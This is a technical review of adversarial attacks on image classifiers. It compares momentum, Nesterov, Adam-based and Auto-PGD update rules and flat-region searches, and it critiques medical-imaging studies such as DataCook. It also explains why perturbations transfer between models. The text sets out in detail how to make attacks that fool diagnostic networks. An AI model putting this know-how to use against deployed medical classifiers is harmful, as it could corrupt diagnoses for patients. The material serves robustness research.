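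*Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao et al., 2017) introduced momentum attacks, which won both attack tracks of that year's NIPS competition. The attacks divide each gradient by its L1 norm, ‖g‖₁, before adding it to a running sum, because gradient size varied widely between steps and a few large gradients would otherwise dominate. Transfer worked best with the decay factor μ near 1. At μ = 1, all gradients since the start count equally.

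The published Nesterov formula divides the gradient by ‖g‖₁, which leaves an average absolute gradient of 1/150,528 in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. With steps of 1.6 grey levels, the look-ahead would then be only about 0.00001 of a grey level. Dividing by the mean absolute gradient instead makes the look-ahead about as long as a normal step. For plain momentum, the choice of divisor makes no difference, because the update uses only the sign of m.

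Variance tuning adds a correction V to the current image's gradient g. V is the average gradient of images near a point minus the gradient at that point. *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning* (2021) calculates V at the previous step's image. Wang and colleagues' formula uses the current image, so g + V is the average gradient of its neighbours.

Zou, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Making Adversarial Examples More Transferable and Indistinguishable*, replaced the sign with the tanh function, which is close to 1 or −1 for large inputs and close to the input itself for small ones. They wanted pixels with small gradients to move less, but Adam divides out the overall size of each pixel's gradient, so the pixels that move less are mainly those whose gradient keeps changing sign. The step sizes α_t grow during the attack and add up to ε.

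### One pixel through three updates

In this example, a pixel has an original value of 120, the step is 1 grey level and the budget is 4. The pixel's gradient is 4, then −1, then −1, in arbitrary units, and ‖g‖₁ stays constant. The settings are μ = 1, β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and a negligible δ.

| Step | Gradient | Sign rule | Momentum | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 121 | 121 | 121.00 |
| 2 | −1 | 120 | 122 | 121.47 |
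| 3 | −1 | 119 | 123 | 121.67 |

The sign rule gives each small negative gradient the same weight as the large positive one, so the pixel ends below its original value. Under momentum, the running total is proportional to 4, 3 and 2, so the pixel rises by a full step each time. Adam's ratio m̂/√v̂ is 1.00, 0.47 and 0.20, and the pixel rises by less and less as the gradients disagree. (In a real attack the three images would differ after the second step, and so would their third gradients.)

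### When the loss changes scale

Multiplying the loss by 100 throughout the attack multiplies every gradient by 100. Adam's m̂ and √v̂ both become 100 times as large, so their ratio stays the same. The sign and momentum rules also give the same image as before, and only the plain gradient rule takes longer steps.

Now suppose that only the third gradient becomes ten times as large, at every pixel, so the three gradients at this pixel are 4, −1 and −10. The sign rule takes the same step because the third gradient is still negative. The momentum rule also takes the same step because it divides the gradient by ‖g‖₁, which is also ten times as large. Adam does not normalise each step's gradient separately, so its step changes. The ratio at the third step is −0.45 instead of 0.20, and the pixel falls to 121.02 instead of rising to 121.67.

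Cross-entropy routinely changes the scale of the gradient during an attack. With two classes, its gradient is the margin gradient multiplied by the probability of the wrong class. As an attack moves an image from a logit gap of 3 in favour of the true class to a gap of −1, that probability rises from 0.05 to 0.73, about 15-fold. PGD and the momentum attack still produce the same image with either loss if the arithmetic is exact. Adam produces different images because later gradients count for more under cross-entropy. If a tester uses Adam to compare the two losses on a yes-or-no diagnosis, any difference comes from this change of scale, since the two gradients point the same way.

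Even a constant rescaling matters once gradients are as small as δ, which is often 10⁻⁸. For the melanoma with logits of 12, 2 and 1, the weights in the cross-entropy gradient add up to about 0.00006. If each logit difference changes by 0.001 per unit of a pixel's brightness, that pixel's gradient is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, and Adam's first step is 86% of its normal length. Some versions of Adam put δ inside the square root, as Zou and colleagues do when they write out the standard algorithm, and the first step is then only 0.06% of its normal length.

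Attacks with the same name can use different optimisers. Carlini and Wagner's original attack (CW) uses Adam with an adjustable learning rate, according to *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2019), but the attack that Ma and colleagues call CW took the same signed steps as PGD.

### Step size, starting point and stopping rule

Many transfer attacks set the step size α to ε/T, where T is the number of steps, so that no pixel can change by more than ε. A pixel then changes by the full ε only if it moves in the same direction at every step. If it moves up seven times out of ten and down three times, it ends 0.4ε above its original value. Tao and colleagues also point out that the attacker has to choose the number of steps in advance and start again to try a different number.

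A fixed step size can also keep the attack from converging. If the loss is highest when a pixel is at 122.5, signed steps of one grey level make the pixel jump between 122 and 123 indefinitely. Smaller steps would bring it closer to 122.5, but more steps of the same size would not.

PGD's random start helps an attacker who runs the attack several times and keeps the best result, but it can weaken a single short run. With ten steps of ε/10, a pixel that starts ε below its original value can rise no higher than that value. If the gradient stays positive, a pixel with a uniformly random start ends on average 0.75ε above its original value, whereas one that starts at its original value ends ε above it. Tao and colleagues used these settings to attack a ResNet-34 trained on ImageNet. The random start lowered success on that network from 99.6% to 98.7%, while transfer to Inception-v3 barely changed,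 from 20.6% to 20.5%.

Stopping at the first misclassification saves computation and is enough for counting errors in a direct attack. It works poorly for transfer, because an image just across the surrogate's decision boundary may not be across the victim's. The attack can instead run all the steps and keep the image with the highest loss. With three or more classes and cross-entropy, the model may still classify that image correctly even if it misclassified an earlier one, so a tester should also save any misclassified image.

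### Auto-PGD

Auto-PGD adjusts its own step size, so the tester only has to choose the number of steps. Croce and Hein introduced it in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, after finding that PGD's loss soon stopped rising at most fixed step sizes. With very small steps, the loss took longer to level off, but the results were no better. They conclude that the number of steps is a poor indicator of an attack's strength.

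The first step is 2ε, long enough to move a pixel from one end of its allowed range to the other. In a run of 100 steps, the algorithm checks progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the step size was not halved at the last check and the best loss has not improved since. After each halving, it returns to the best image so far, so it searches widely at first and then refines the best image it has found.

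Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD, with and without momentum, on 43 networks trained to resist attacks. With cross-entropy, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks. Most of the exceptions were networks with masked gradients, where a constant step of 2ε worked best. Average accuracy under attack was 54.00% with Auto-PGD and 54.84% with the strongest fixed-step version, PGD with momentum and a step of ε/4. Replacing cross-entropy with the margin loss in that fixed-step version reduced accuracy to 50.42%, so the loss made more difference than the optimiser on these networks.

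### Why a strong direct attack can transfer badly

Auto-PGD loses its advantage when its adversarial images are transferred to another model. In Tao and colleagues' experiments, with a budget of 8 grey levels, it succeeded on 99.6% of images on the ResNet-34 surrogate but only 20.8% on Inception-v3, about the same as plain iteration. Adding momentum raised success on Inception-v3 to 36.8%, and replacing the sign function in the momentum attack with Adam-like scaling raised it only to 38.4%, so most of the gain came from accumulating gradients.

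Wang and colleagues compared many more update rules in their February 2026 benchmark. They ran untargeted attacks on an ImageNet ResNet-50, with a budget of 16 grey levels and ten steps of 1.6 grey levels each. The last column averages the results for the seven unprotected victim models, excluding the surrogate.

| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | Seven victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2% | 54.6% | 28.5% |
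| Plain iteration (I-FGSM) | 99.6% | 36.5% | 19.6% |
| Momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 34.3% |
| Nesterov | 100.0% | 66.5% | 37.6% |
| Adam-tanh | 99.7% | 52.9% | 31.5% |
| Variance tuning | 99.6% | 70.8% | 54.6% |
| GRA | 97.5% | 84.6% | 71.7% |
| PGN | 98.7% | 88.7% | 75.7% |
| MEF | 99.3% | 95.3% | 86.7% |

Plain iteration succeeds twice as often as FGSM on the surrogate, but its attacks transfer worst. GRA does slightly worse than plain iteration on the surrogate, yet it fools VGG-16 more than twice as often. An attacker therefore can't use success on the surrogate to choose an optimiser for transfer.

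FGSM fooled VGG-16 more often than it fooled the network that supplied the gradient. Wang and colleagues don't state whether they excluded images the victims had already misclassified, so ordinary errors may account for part of VGG-16's rate. Those errors can't explain why plain iteration transfers worse than FGSM, since both methods were tested on the same images and victims. Dong and colleagues had found the same pattern in 2017 using only images that all their networks classified correctly. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, the transfer rate to Inception-v4 was 28.2% for FGSM, 22.8% for plain iteration and 48.8% for momentum.

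One possible explanation for why attacks that take many small steps can transfer poorly is overfitting. Computing a perturbation resembles training, with the pixels corresponding to the weights, the surrogate model to the training data, and the victim model to the test data. Networks trained on similar images have similar decision boundaries, but each also has small regions where its prediction changes and other networks' predictions do not. Many small steps can lead the image into such a region. A single large step is too coarse to find one, and momentum can carry the image past it.

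Two of their measurements support this account. As the number of steps rose from one to ten, transfer gradually fell under plain iteration but stayed high under momentum. Successive perturbations also pointed in more similar directions with momentum.

The update rule also affects how far an attack moves each pixel within the limit ε. FGSM moves nearly every pixel by the full ε, while plain iteration with steps of ε/T leaves a pixel short of ε whenever its gradient changes sign. Momentum reduces these reversals, so its perturbations tend to have a larger L2 norm than those of plain iteration. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the larger norm may itself help transfer. Comparing the rules at equal L2 norm as well as equal ε would separate this effect from any other benefit of the update rule.

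Zou and colleagues provide some evidence that transfer doesn't depend only on the size of the perturbation. They started from a momentum attack that also blurred the gradient and randomly resized the image, and tested it on six victim models with defences. Replacing momentum with Adam and the sign with tanh reduced the average change per pixel from 10.46 to 7.86 grey levels, while the success rate rose slightly, from 82.0% to 83.1%. In the benchmark, where the attacks used neither blurring nor resizing, Adam-tanh transferred slightly worse than momentum, so its advantage may depend on the rest of the attack.

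Wang and colleagues conclude that optimisers that converge faster tend to produce attacks that transfer better. Auto-PGD is a counterexample, because it reached a higher loss than fixed-step PGD on hardened networks but its attacks transferred no better than those from plain iteration.

### Searching for flat regions of the loss

If overfitting is the problem, an attacker should prefer an image where the surrogate's loss stays high for similar images too. Suppose the loss along one direction has a narrow spike of 10 at 3 grey levels and a plateau of 6 between 5 and 9. An optimiser that only maximises the loss will favour the spike. If the victim's loss has the same shape but is shifted up by one grey level, the image at 3 misses the spike, while an image at 7 is still on the plateau.

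One way to search for such a plateau is to solve

max over x′ of [ min over n of ℓ(x′ + n, y) ]

where x′ stays within ε of the original image and n is a small extra change. The inner step finds the extra change that harms the attack most, and the outer step makes the loss high even then. This is the approach of RAP, or reverse adversarial perturbation. PGN penalises large gradients, because the loss changes little where the gradient is small. MEF samples difficult points in the neighbourhood and looks for an image whose loss stays high among them. GRA averages the gradients of nearby images and reduces the movement of pixels whose gradient changes sign between steps.

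The success of these attacks is consistent with the flatness explanation but doesn't show that flatness is the cause. The attacks compute several gradients per step, so ten steps of GRA take more computation than ten steps of plain momentum. Tao and colleagues timed NCS, one of the strongest attacks in their comparison, at 288 seconds on a task that took 21 seconds with momentum. The more transferable attacks also altered the images more. The FID score, which measures how far a set of altered images differs statistically from the originals, was 11.7 for plain iteration, 30.3 for momentum and 56.4 for PGN, all with the same ε. A fair test would give each optimiser the same number of gradient calculations and compare the results when the changes to the images are equally visible.

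### What medical studies have varied

Kovalev and Voynov (2019) varied the settings of an attack on medical images but not its update rule. They used one architecture, Inception-v3, for eight tasks, including detecting tuberculosis, recognising a rotated aorta and telling tumour from normal tissue. They tested values of ε from 0.02 to 0.20 in steps of 0.02 and kept the learning rate fixed. Success rose with ε in seven tasks. It also rose with the number of steps, but not clearly with the size of the training set.

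Kovalev and Voynov don't make clear what ε limited. They don't give the pixel scale, and their formula clips the gradient instead of the altered image. If their software did the same, ε limited the length of each step, and the total change could keep growing with the number of steps. The rising success rates would then reflect longer steps as well as a larger budget.

The aorta task was the exception, where attack success fell as ε grew. Kovalev and Voynov suggest that large perturbations may overshoot the wrong class when the learning rate is fixed. With only two classes, an overshooting image would have to cross back into the correct one. Repeating the attack with an adaptive step size, such as Auto-PGD's, could have tested this explanation, because the step shrinks when progress stalls.

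Other medical results are also poor evidence for ranking optimisers. Ma and colleagues ran BIM and PGD with different step sizes and numbers of steps, and both attacks left almost no images correctly classified, so a better optimiser could not have done noticeably better. Comparing the smallest perturbation budget at which each optimiser succeeds would be more informative.

Qi and colleagues compared PGD with SMIA, which uses a different loss, so their experiment doesn't isolate the optimiser's effect either. An experiment on MedMNIST images compared Adam with momentum. But none of these three studies tested Nesterov steps, variance tuning, Auto-PGD or a search for flat regions in a controlled comparison on scans.

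The ranking on photographs may not hold for medical images. The benchmark's budget of 16 grey levels is about six times the 2.6 levels that Bortsova and colleagues used. Over ten equal steps, a budget of 2.6 allows about a quarter of a grey level per step, and saving the image as an 8-bit file rounds away any total change below half a level. Adam-tanh may lose more of its effect to this rounding than momentum does, because it leaves many pixels with small changes, while momentum pushes more pixels to the budget's limit.

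## An experiment that varies loss, label and optimiser together

*DataCook*, which Shang and colleagues posted in March 2024, varies the loss, the label and the optimiser on the same medical images and networks. Its purpose is copyright protection rather than robustness testing, so most of its headline results concern protection, and the attack figures appear only in the supplementary tables.

### Altering images to protect copyright

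A hospital that shares a set of scans can't control what others do with a model trained on them. DataCook alters every image before the hospital distributes it. A model trained on the altered images should work on other altered images but fail on unaltered ones. Anyone who wants to use the model then needs the hospital to alter each new scan, which it can refuse to do.

To alter the images, Shang and colleagues train a surrogate on the originals and compute a perturbation from its gradients. The perturbation can lower the score of the chosen label, as in an ordinary attack, or raise it. Raising it produces what they call an anti-adversarial image, which the surrogate classifies more confidently than the original. They recommend anti-adversarial images for protection, but also ran ordinary attacks for comparison.

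The main experiments used 11 of the 12 two-dimensional MedMNIST datasets, with images 28 pixels across. They left out the chest X-ray set because its images can show several findings at once. The four networks were ResNet-18, ResNet-50, VGG-16 and ConvNeXt-Tiny. The altered images had to keep an SSIM above 0.8, rather than stay within a budget ε.

Two losses, three labels and two optimisers allow twelve combinations, of which the study ran six:

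- log-probability with the true label, using Adam;
- logit with the true label, using Adam;
- log-probability with the predicted label, using Adam;
- logit with the predicted label, using Adam;
- logit with the predicted label, using gradient descent with momentum;
- logit with the current top class, using Adam.

The log-probability loss is the cross-entropy. The meaning of "logit" is less clear, because the paper describes it as the "logistic probability", which could mean either the raw logit or the softmax probability.

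### One direct attack among four measurements

For each combination, Shang and colleagues trained a second network on the altered images, which they call the protected model. They tested both networks on clean and altered images:

| Network | Clean images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under direct attack |
| Protected model | Success of the copyright protection | Usefulness to authorised users |

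Only the surrogate's accuracy on altered images measures a direct attack, because only there does the network under test supply the gradients.

The protected model's accuracy on altered images does not test transfer, even though the perturbation comes from another network. The victim in a transfer attack was not trained on the perturbations, whereas the protected model was trained on thousands of images that contained them. If it classifies altered images well, it may have learned what the perturbations look like. The researchers could have tested transfer by running the VGG-16 that they had trained on clean images on the images altered with ResNet-18, but the published tables contain no such test.

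### DermaMNIST in full

DermaMNIST contains photographs of seven types of skin lesion. The ResNet-18 surrogate classified 74.4% of the clean images correctly. After each ordinary attack, the accuracies were:

| Loss | Label | Optimiser | Surrogate, altered | Protected model, clean | Protected model, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | True | Adam | 3.1% | 68.9% | 85.8% |
| Logit | True | Adam | 5.8% | 70.1% | 84.1% |
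| Logit | Predicted | Momentum | 10.9% | 69.7% | 71.3% |
| Log-probability | Predicted | Adam | 14.2% | 69.4% | 71.1% |
| Logit | Predicted | Adam | 16.1% | 68.6% | 71.5% |
| Logit | Top class | Adam | 30.3% | 68.5% | 69.5% |
| Random noise | – | – | 72.8% | 74.7% | 74.3% |

In the direct attack, the choice of label matters more than the loss or the optimiser. Following the current top class leaves the classifier with about twice as much accuracy as keeping the predicted label, which is consistent with the tendency of attacks that follow the top class to oscillate around the decision boundary. Changing the loss shifts accuracy by less than three percentage points, and changing the optimiser shifts it by about five.

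Judged by accuracy, the copyright protection barely works for ResNet-18 on this dataset, because every protected model still classifies more than 68% of clean images correctly. But accuracy is a poor guide here, since about two-thirds of the lesions are ordinary moles and a network that labelled every image a mole would score 67%. Protection works much better on VGG-16 and ConvNeXt-Tiny when the ordinary attack uses the true label. Their protected models then classify only 24.1% and 27.1% of clean images correctly with the log-probability loss, and 14.3% and 8.9% with the logit loss.

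### The loss and the label across eleven datasets

Shang and colleagues publish averages for the protected models but not for the direct attacks. Averaging their results for the eleven datasets gives the following accuracies for the surrogates:

| Attack | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | ConvNeXt-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 78.0% | 77.8% | 67.6% |
| Random noise | 68.5% | 70.3% | 65.4% | 62.0% |
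| Log-probability, true, Adam | 1.9% | 6.5% | 8.3% | 0.9% |
| Logit, true, Adam | 2.9% | 11.4% | 10.1% | 3.4% |
| Log-probability, predicted, Adam | 13.2% | 15.8% | 18.1% | 14.0% |
| Logit, predicted, Adam | 11.9% | 19.3% | 16.8% | 9.7% |
| Logit, predicted, momentum | 13.3% | 36.4% | 18.7% | 8.2% |
| Logit, top class, Adam | 23.5% | 33.1% | 24.8% | 18.5% |

Log-probability is the stronger loss on all four networks when the attack uses the true label, but the logit loss appears stronger on three of them when the attack uses the predicted label. This reversal probably has little to do with how well either loss turns correct diagnoses into wrong ones.

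When the surrogate classifies an image correctly, the predicted label is the true label, so the two attacks are identical. If the true-label attack leaves 0% accuracy, it has caused the surrogate to misclassify every image it originally got right, and the predicted-label attack should do the same. Any accuracy that remains under the predicted-label attack must then come from images that the surrogate originally got wrong and the attack corrected.

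In six cases with more than two classes, both losses left 0% accuracy with the true label. The last two columns show how many images, as a share of the whole test set, the predicted-label attack corrected:

| Network and dataset | Errors before the attack | Corrected, log-probability | Corrected, logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Tiny, skin lesions | 29.4% | 15.5% | 5.2% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny, retinal OCT scans | 36.1% | 10.9% | 4.7% |
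| ConvNeXt-Tiny, blood cells | 15.5% | 5.8% | 1.3% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny, kidney tissue | 43.9% | 13.3% | 2.6% |
| ResNet-18, retinal OCT scans | 34.5% | 13.5% | 7.0% |
| ResNet-18, retinal photographs | 50.5% | 13.3% | 14.2% |

In five of the six cases, the log-probability loss (cross-entropy) corrected about two to five times as many errors as the logit loss. The gradients suggest that this is because cross-entropy raises the most probable rival class more than the others, and when the network is wrong, that rival is often the correct diagnosis. Lowering a raw logit doesn't favour any particular rival. Both losses overturned every correct diagnosis in all six cases. The logit loss therefore looks stronger with predicted labels only because it corrects fewer errors.

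The pattern also suggests, but doesn't prove, that "logit" means the raw logit. The softmax probability and its logarithm have parallel gradients, so those two losses should correct similar numbers of errors, though Adam's rescaling could make the numbers differ somewhat.

### Adam and momentum

Unlike the momentum attacks used for transfer, the momentum rule in this study keeps the size of the gradient instead of taking its sign.

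The better optimiser depended on the network. Adam reduced accuracy more than momentum on all eleven datasets with ResNet-50 and on eight with ResNet-18. Momentum was stronger on seven datasets with VGG-16 and on six with ConvNeXt-Tiny, where the two optimisers tied on three others.

The widest gap occurred on BreastMNIST, a two-class set of breast ultrasound images:

| Network | Clean | Adam | Momentum |
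|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 75.6% | 21.2% | 21.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 74.4% | 24.4% | 62.8% |
| VGG-16 | 80.1% | 18.6% | 73.7% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 69.9% | 26.9% | 26.9% |

This dataset alone decides which optimiser has the better average on VGG-16. Without it, momentum would leave 13.2% accuracy and Adam 16.6%.

A likely cause of the gap is that every attack used the same learning rate, 0.005. Adam's first step changes almost every pixel by 0.005, however small the gradient. If a pixel's gradient is 0.01, the first momentum step changes that pixel by 0.00005, a hundredth as much. Networks with small gradients would therefore resist attacks that use momentum but not those that use Adam. A fair comparison would tune the learning rate separately for each optimiser.

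Accuracy also makes the momentum attack look weaker than it was. VGG-16 still classified 115 of the 156 test images correctly (73.7%), but a network that never reported cancer would do almost as well, because 114 of the images show no cancer. The attack reduced the AUC from 0.833 to 0.501, no better than guessing. Adam reduced it to 0.301, so VGG-16 usually gave images without cancer a higher cancer score than images with it.

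In a more extreme example from the same study, the attack used the true label on a ResNet-50 that classified rib fractures in three-dimensional scans. Accuracy stayed at exactly 43.3%, while the AUC fell from 0.473 to 0. The corresponding anti-adversarial images also left accuracy unchanged but raised the AUC to 1. Measuring only accuracy would therefore miss the effect of both perturbations.

### Testing the 1 − a rule

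If an attack on the predicted label changes every answer in a two-class task, accuracy should fall to 1 − a, where a is the clean accuracy. ResNet-18's result on BreastMNIST seems at first to break this rule. Its published clean accuracy was 75.6%, so its accuracy under attack should be at least 24.4%, but the log-probability attack reduced it to 21.2%.

Anti-adversarial images provide a second way to measure a. Raising the score of the class the network already prefers shouldn't change its answer, so the surrogate's accuracy on these images should equal its clean accuracy. For the log-probability loss with the predicted label, the results are:

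| Network | Published clean accuracy | Accuracy on anti-adversarial images | Accuracy under attack | Sum of the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 75.6% | 78.8% | 21.2% | 100.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 74.4% | 78.2% | 23.1% | 101.3% |
| VGG-16 | 80.1% | 81.4% | 18.6% | 100.0% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 69.9% | 80.1% | 19.9% | 100.0% |

The rule fits three networks exactly and is off by two images for ResNet-50. The published clean accuracies probably come from a different training run or saved version of each network than the one used to compute the gradients.

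The results are similar on PneumoniaMNIST at 224 pixels. The four networks' accuracies were 13.3%, 16.7%, 16.8% and 19.6% under the predicted-label attack and 86.7%, 83.3%, 83.2% and 80.4% on anti-adversarial images, so each network's two accuracies add up to 100%. The published table for these larger images appears to swap the names of the two kinds of perturbation, because the rows called adversarial report accuracies near 100% when the true label is used, which an attack on that label can't produce.

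These attacks changed every prediction, even though up to 23% accuracy remained. The logit loss left the same accuracy as the other loss on ResNet-18 (21.2%) and VGG-16 (18.6%), where both losses had changed every prediction.

### A perturbation can carry the diagnosis

Protected ResNet-18 networks, trained on anti-adversarial images made with the true label and the logit loss, averaged 98.9% accuracy on altered test images, compared with 76.8% for networks trained and tested on clean images. The higher accuracy reflects label leaking, not better recognition of the diseases. The researchers had used the true label to alter the test images as well, and the networks had learned to infer it from the imperceptible perturbations.

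Shang and colleagues describe this as a loss of performance because they score usefulness by the absolute difference from the surrogate's clean accuracy, so a gain of 22 percentage points counts the same as a fall of 22. The gain has no clinical value in any case, because the true label would be unavailable for a new patient.

With the predicted label, the perturbation encodes the surrogate's prediction instead. A protected model that detects this signal should score about as well as the surrogate, and it does. For anti-adversarial images made with the logit loss and Adam, the ResNet-18 results were 93.7% for both networks on blood cells, 86.7% for both on one set of abdominal CT images, and 74.4% and 74.5% on skin lesions. The study presents this agreement as evidence that the perturbation keeps the data useful. It may mean only that authorised users receive the surrogate's diagnosis, including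 its mistakes. Comparing the two networks' predictions image by image would show whether that is the case.

In a further experiment that supports this reading, Shang and colleagues trained a network on the perturbations alone, and it performed as well as one trained on the images.

This connects to a well-known experiment by Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, which Shang and colleagues cite. It had five steps:

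1. Train a network on ordinary photographs.
2. Choose another class for each training image, and perturb the image slightly until the network gives that class.
3. Relabel the image with the new class, although a person would still see the original one.
4. Train a new network on these apparently mislabelled images.
5. Test the new network on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

The new network did much better than chance. Its training data included dogs labelled "dog" only by accident, but it could recognise dogs because the perturbations towards "dog" contained patterns also found in real dog photographs. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that such perturbations exploit patterns that people can't see but that help to predict the label.

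DataCook's ordinary attacks push a healthy scan towards "diseased" but keep the label "healthy", so a network trained on the result may learn that the disease pattern means health. It should then do worse than guessing on clean scans. Anti-adversarial images pair each pattern with the matching label and should do less harm.

The results mostly agree. A ResNet-18 trained on ordinary attacked images of retinal OCT scans, made with the true label and the logit loss, scored 11.7% on clean scans. Guessing would give 25%, since the four classes are equally common. Its AUC was 0.258, so the ranking had partly reversed. The network trained on the equivalent anti-adversarial images scored 60.7%. Averaged over the eleven datasets, accuracy on clean images fell by 35 percentage points with the ordinary attack and 13 with the anti-adversarial one. The ordinary attack also caused the larger drop in the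 other three architectures.

BreastMNIST looks like an exception, since ResNet-18 kept 70.5% accuracy after training on ordinary attacked images and only 47.4% after training on anti-adversarial ones. But its AUC was higher after anti-adversarial training (0.799 versus 0.579), consistent with the other results. With predicted labels, the AUC was instead lower after anti-adversarial training (0.559 versus 0.647), so the explanation doesn't cover every result.

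A related technique alters images so that models can't learn from them without permission. Work on these "unlearnable examples" suggests that the protection is hard to generalise. Vanderbilt University's *Scale Up Unlearnable Examples Learning with High Performance Computing* (2025) reports that the protection depended on the type of data, and that very large and very small training batches could both cause problems. Shang and colleagues used only one batch size, 128.

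### Small images, unequal stopping points and single runs

A greyscale image 28 pixels across has 784 pixels, compared with 50,176 for one 224 pixels across. Since small changes add up over pixels, results on the smaller images may not hold for full-sized scans. The study repeated part of the experiment on five datasets at 224 pixels, but only with the logit loss and Adam, so it did not compare losses or optimisers at that size.

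The effect of size also varied between networks. When the attack used the true label, ResNet-50 kept between 3.7% and 14.2% accuracy on the small versions of these five datasets, and at most 0.7% on the large ones. ConvNeXt-Tiny was harder to attack on some of the large versions, with accuracy rising from 0% to 14.6% on blood cells and from 5.8% to 30.7% on retinal photographs.

The SSIM limit also doesn't guarantee that the attacks changed the images by the same amount. An attack that stopped at 0.95 and one that stopped at 0.81 would both satisfy it, and the paper gives neither the final SSIM of each attack nor the number of steps. A stronger result may therefore come from a larger change to the image instead of a better loss or optimiser.

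The limit is so loose that random noise reduced ResNet-18's accuracy from 65.5% to 35.6% on retinal OCT scans and from 87.5% to 60.5% on images of colon tissue. Shuffled noise had almost no effect in Bortsova and colleagues' experiments, so DataCook's perturbations are probably much larger relative to what the networks can tolerate.

The tables give one result per combination, with no repeated runs or error ranges. On BreastMNIST, one test image accounts for 0.64 percentage points, so Adam and momentum differ by a single image on ResNet-18. The two estimates of that network's clean accuracy, 75.6% and 78.8%, differ by five images. Gaps of a few points on this dataset are therefore too small to rank the attacks, but chance is unlikely to explain the 55-point gap between the optimisers on VGG-16.

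An experiment would separate the effects of loss, label and optimiser if it ran all twelve combinations on several independently trained surrogates and stopped every attack at the same SSIM.

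## Why an attack on one model works on another

A perturbation computed on a surrogate fools the victim if it also happens to raise the victim's loss. For a small change δ, that loss rises by about Σ_i g_i δ_i, where g is the victim's gradient. The attacker doesn't know g and follows the surrogate's gradient, h, instead. Under an L2 budget ε, the attacker's best choice is δ = εh / ‖h‖₂, which raises the victim's loss by

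ε (g · h) / ‖h‖₂ = ε ‖g‖₂ cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. A direct attack would raise it by ε‖g‖₂. To a first approximation, the transfer attack therefore has cos θ times the effect of the direct one, a result that comes from Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*.

A sign attack sets each δ_i to ε times the sign of h_i. Each pixel then changes the victim's loss by ε|g_i|, raising it where the two models' signs agree and lowering it where they disagree. If all the |g_i| are equal and the signs agree at a share q of the pixels, the transfer attack has q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 times the effect of a direct attack. Agreement at 55% of the pixels gives a tenth of the direct effect.

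A tenth of the direct attack's effect is still far more than random noise achieves. For the linear classifier with 150,528 inputs, a direct attack of one grey level lowered the score by 0.59, while random signs typically moved it by 0.0015. An attack computed on a surrogate with 55% agreement would lower it by 0.059, about 39 times the random effect. Overturning a score of 0.5 would take 0.85 of a grey level with the direct attack and 8.5 grey levels with the transfer attack. Typical random noise would need more than 300, which is beyond the range of an 8-bit image.

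In a real network, the gradient varies in size from pixel to pixel, so sign agreement matters most where the victim's gradient is large. If the signs agree at half the pixels, and those pixels account for 80% of the victim's total absolute gradient, the transfer attack has 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 times the effect of a direct attack.

Measured agreement between networks can be much lower than 55%. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared the gradients of ImageNet networks during attacks that used three or four of them. The average cosine between two networks' gradient signs was 0.0061 with three networks and 0.0053 with four, so the signs agreed at about 50.3% of pixels. By the formula, a transferred attack should have about 0.5% of the effect of a direct one, but these attacks fooled four hardened victim models on 31% of images with three networks and 35% with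 four.

The large budget of 16 grey levels explains part of the gap, and taking several steps probably explains the rest. The three networks' combined gradient had a cosine of only 0.0023 from one step to the next, so it turned by almost 90 degrees within 1.6 grey levels. Momentum sums these gradients, which cancels much of the local variation and may expose a direction that the networks share. The first-order formula is useful for identifying what matters for transfer, but it predicts success rates poorly.

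### What the two models share

Demontis and colleagues tested their formula on small models that distinguished handwritten 8s from 9s or detected Android malware. For the digits, they trained victims and surrogates on separate sets of 5,900 images. They built a simple and a complex version of each kind of model, mostly by changing the regularisation, which penalises large weights. Transfer attacks came closer to doing as much damage as direct attacks when the surrogate's gradient aligned better with the victim's.

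Demontis and colleagues also found that simple victims had smaller gradients than complex victims of the same kind and were harder to fool. Simple surrogates transferred better on average, even when trained on only a fifth of the data. They explain the better transfer by noting that a simple surrogate's loss changes less when the model is retrained on another sample of images. A complex surrogate's loss can have a peak near the original image that is specific to its training set. An attack that stops at such a peak has overfitted the surrogate, which is the same problem that momentum reduces. Their largest neural networks had only two hidden layers, so the results may not extend to a ResNet-50.

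A second explanation is that different models' decision boundaries lie close together. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) moved digit images in a straight line along a perturbation until each of two networks changed its prediction. The surrogate's prediction changed at an average L2 distance of 1.64, and the two networks' boundaries were 0.32 apart on average. An attack that goes about 20% past the surrogate's boundary would therefore typically cross the victim's too. The boundaries were also close together along random directions and along lines towards real images of another class.

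The attack doesn't have to find one exact direction either. Tramèr and colleagues prove that up to 1/α² perpendicular perturbations can each achieve at least a share α of the direct effect. With α = 0.1, that makes 100 directions, if the image has at least 100 pixels. For one pair of digit networks, they found an average of 44 perpendicular perturbations that fooled the surrogate, 25 of which also fooled the victim. For a pair of convolutional networks, an average of 15 fooled the surrogate and 2 also fooled the victim. The perturbations were large, with an L2 norm of up to 5 on images of 784 pixels. A perturbation of norm 5, spread evenly, changes every pixel by 46 grey levels.

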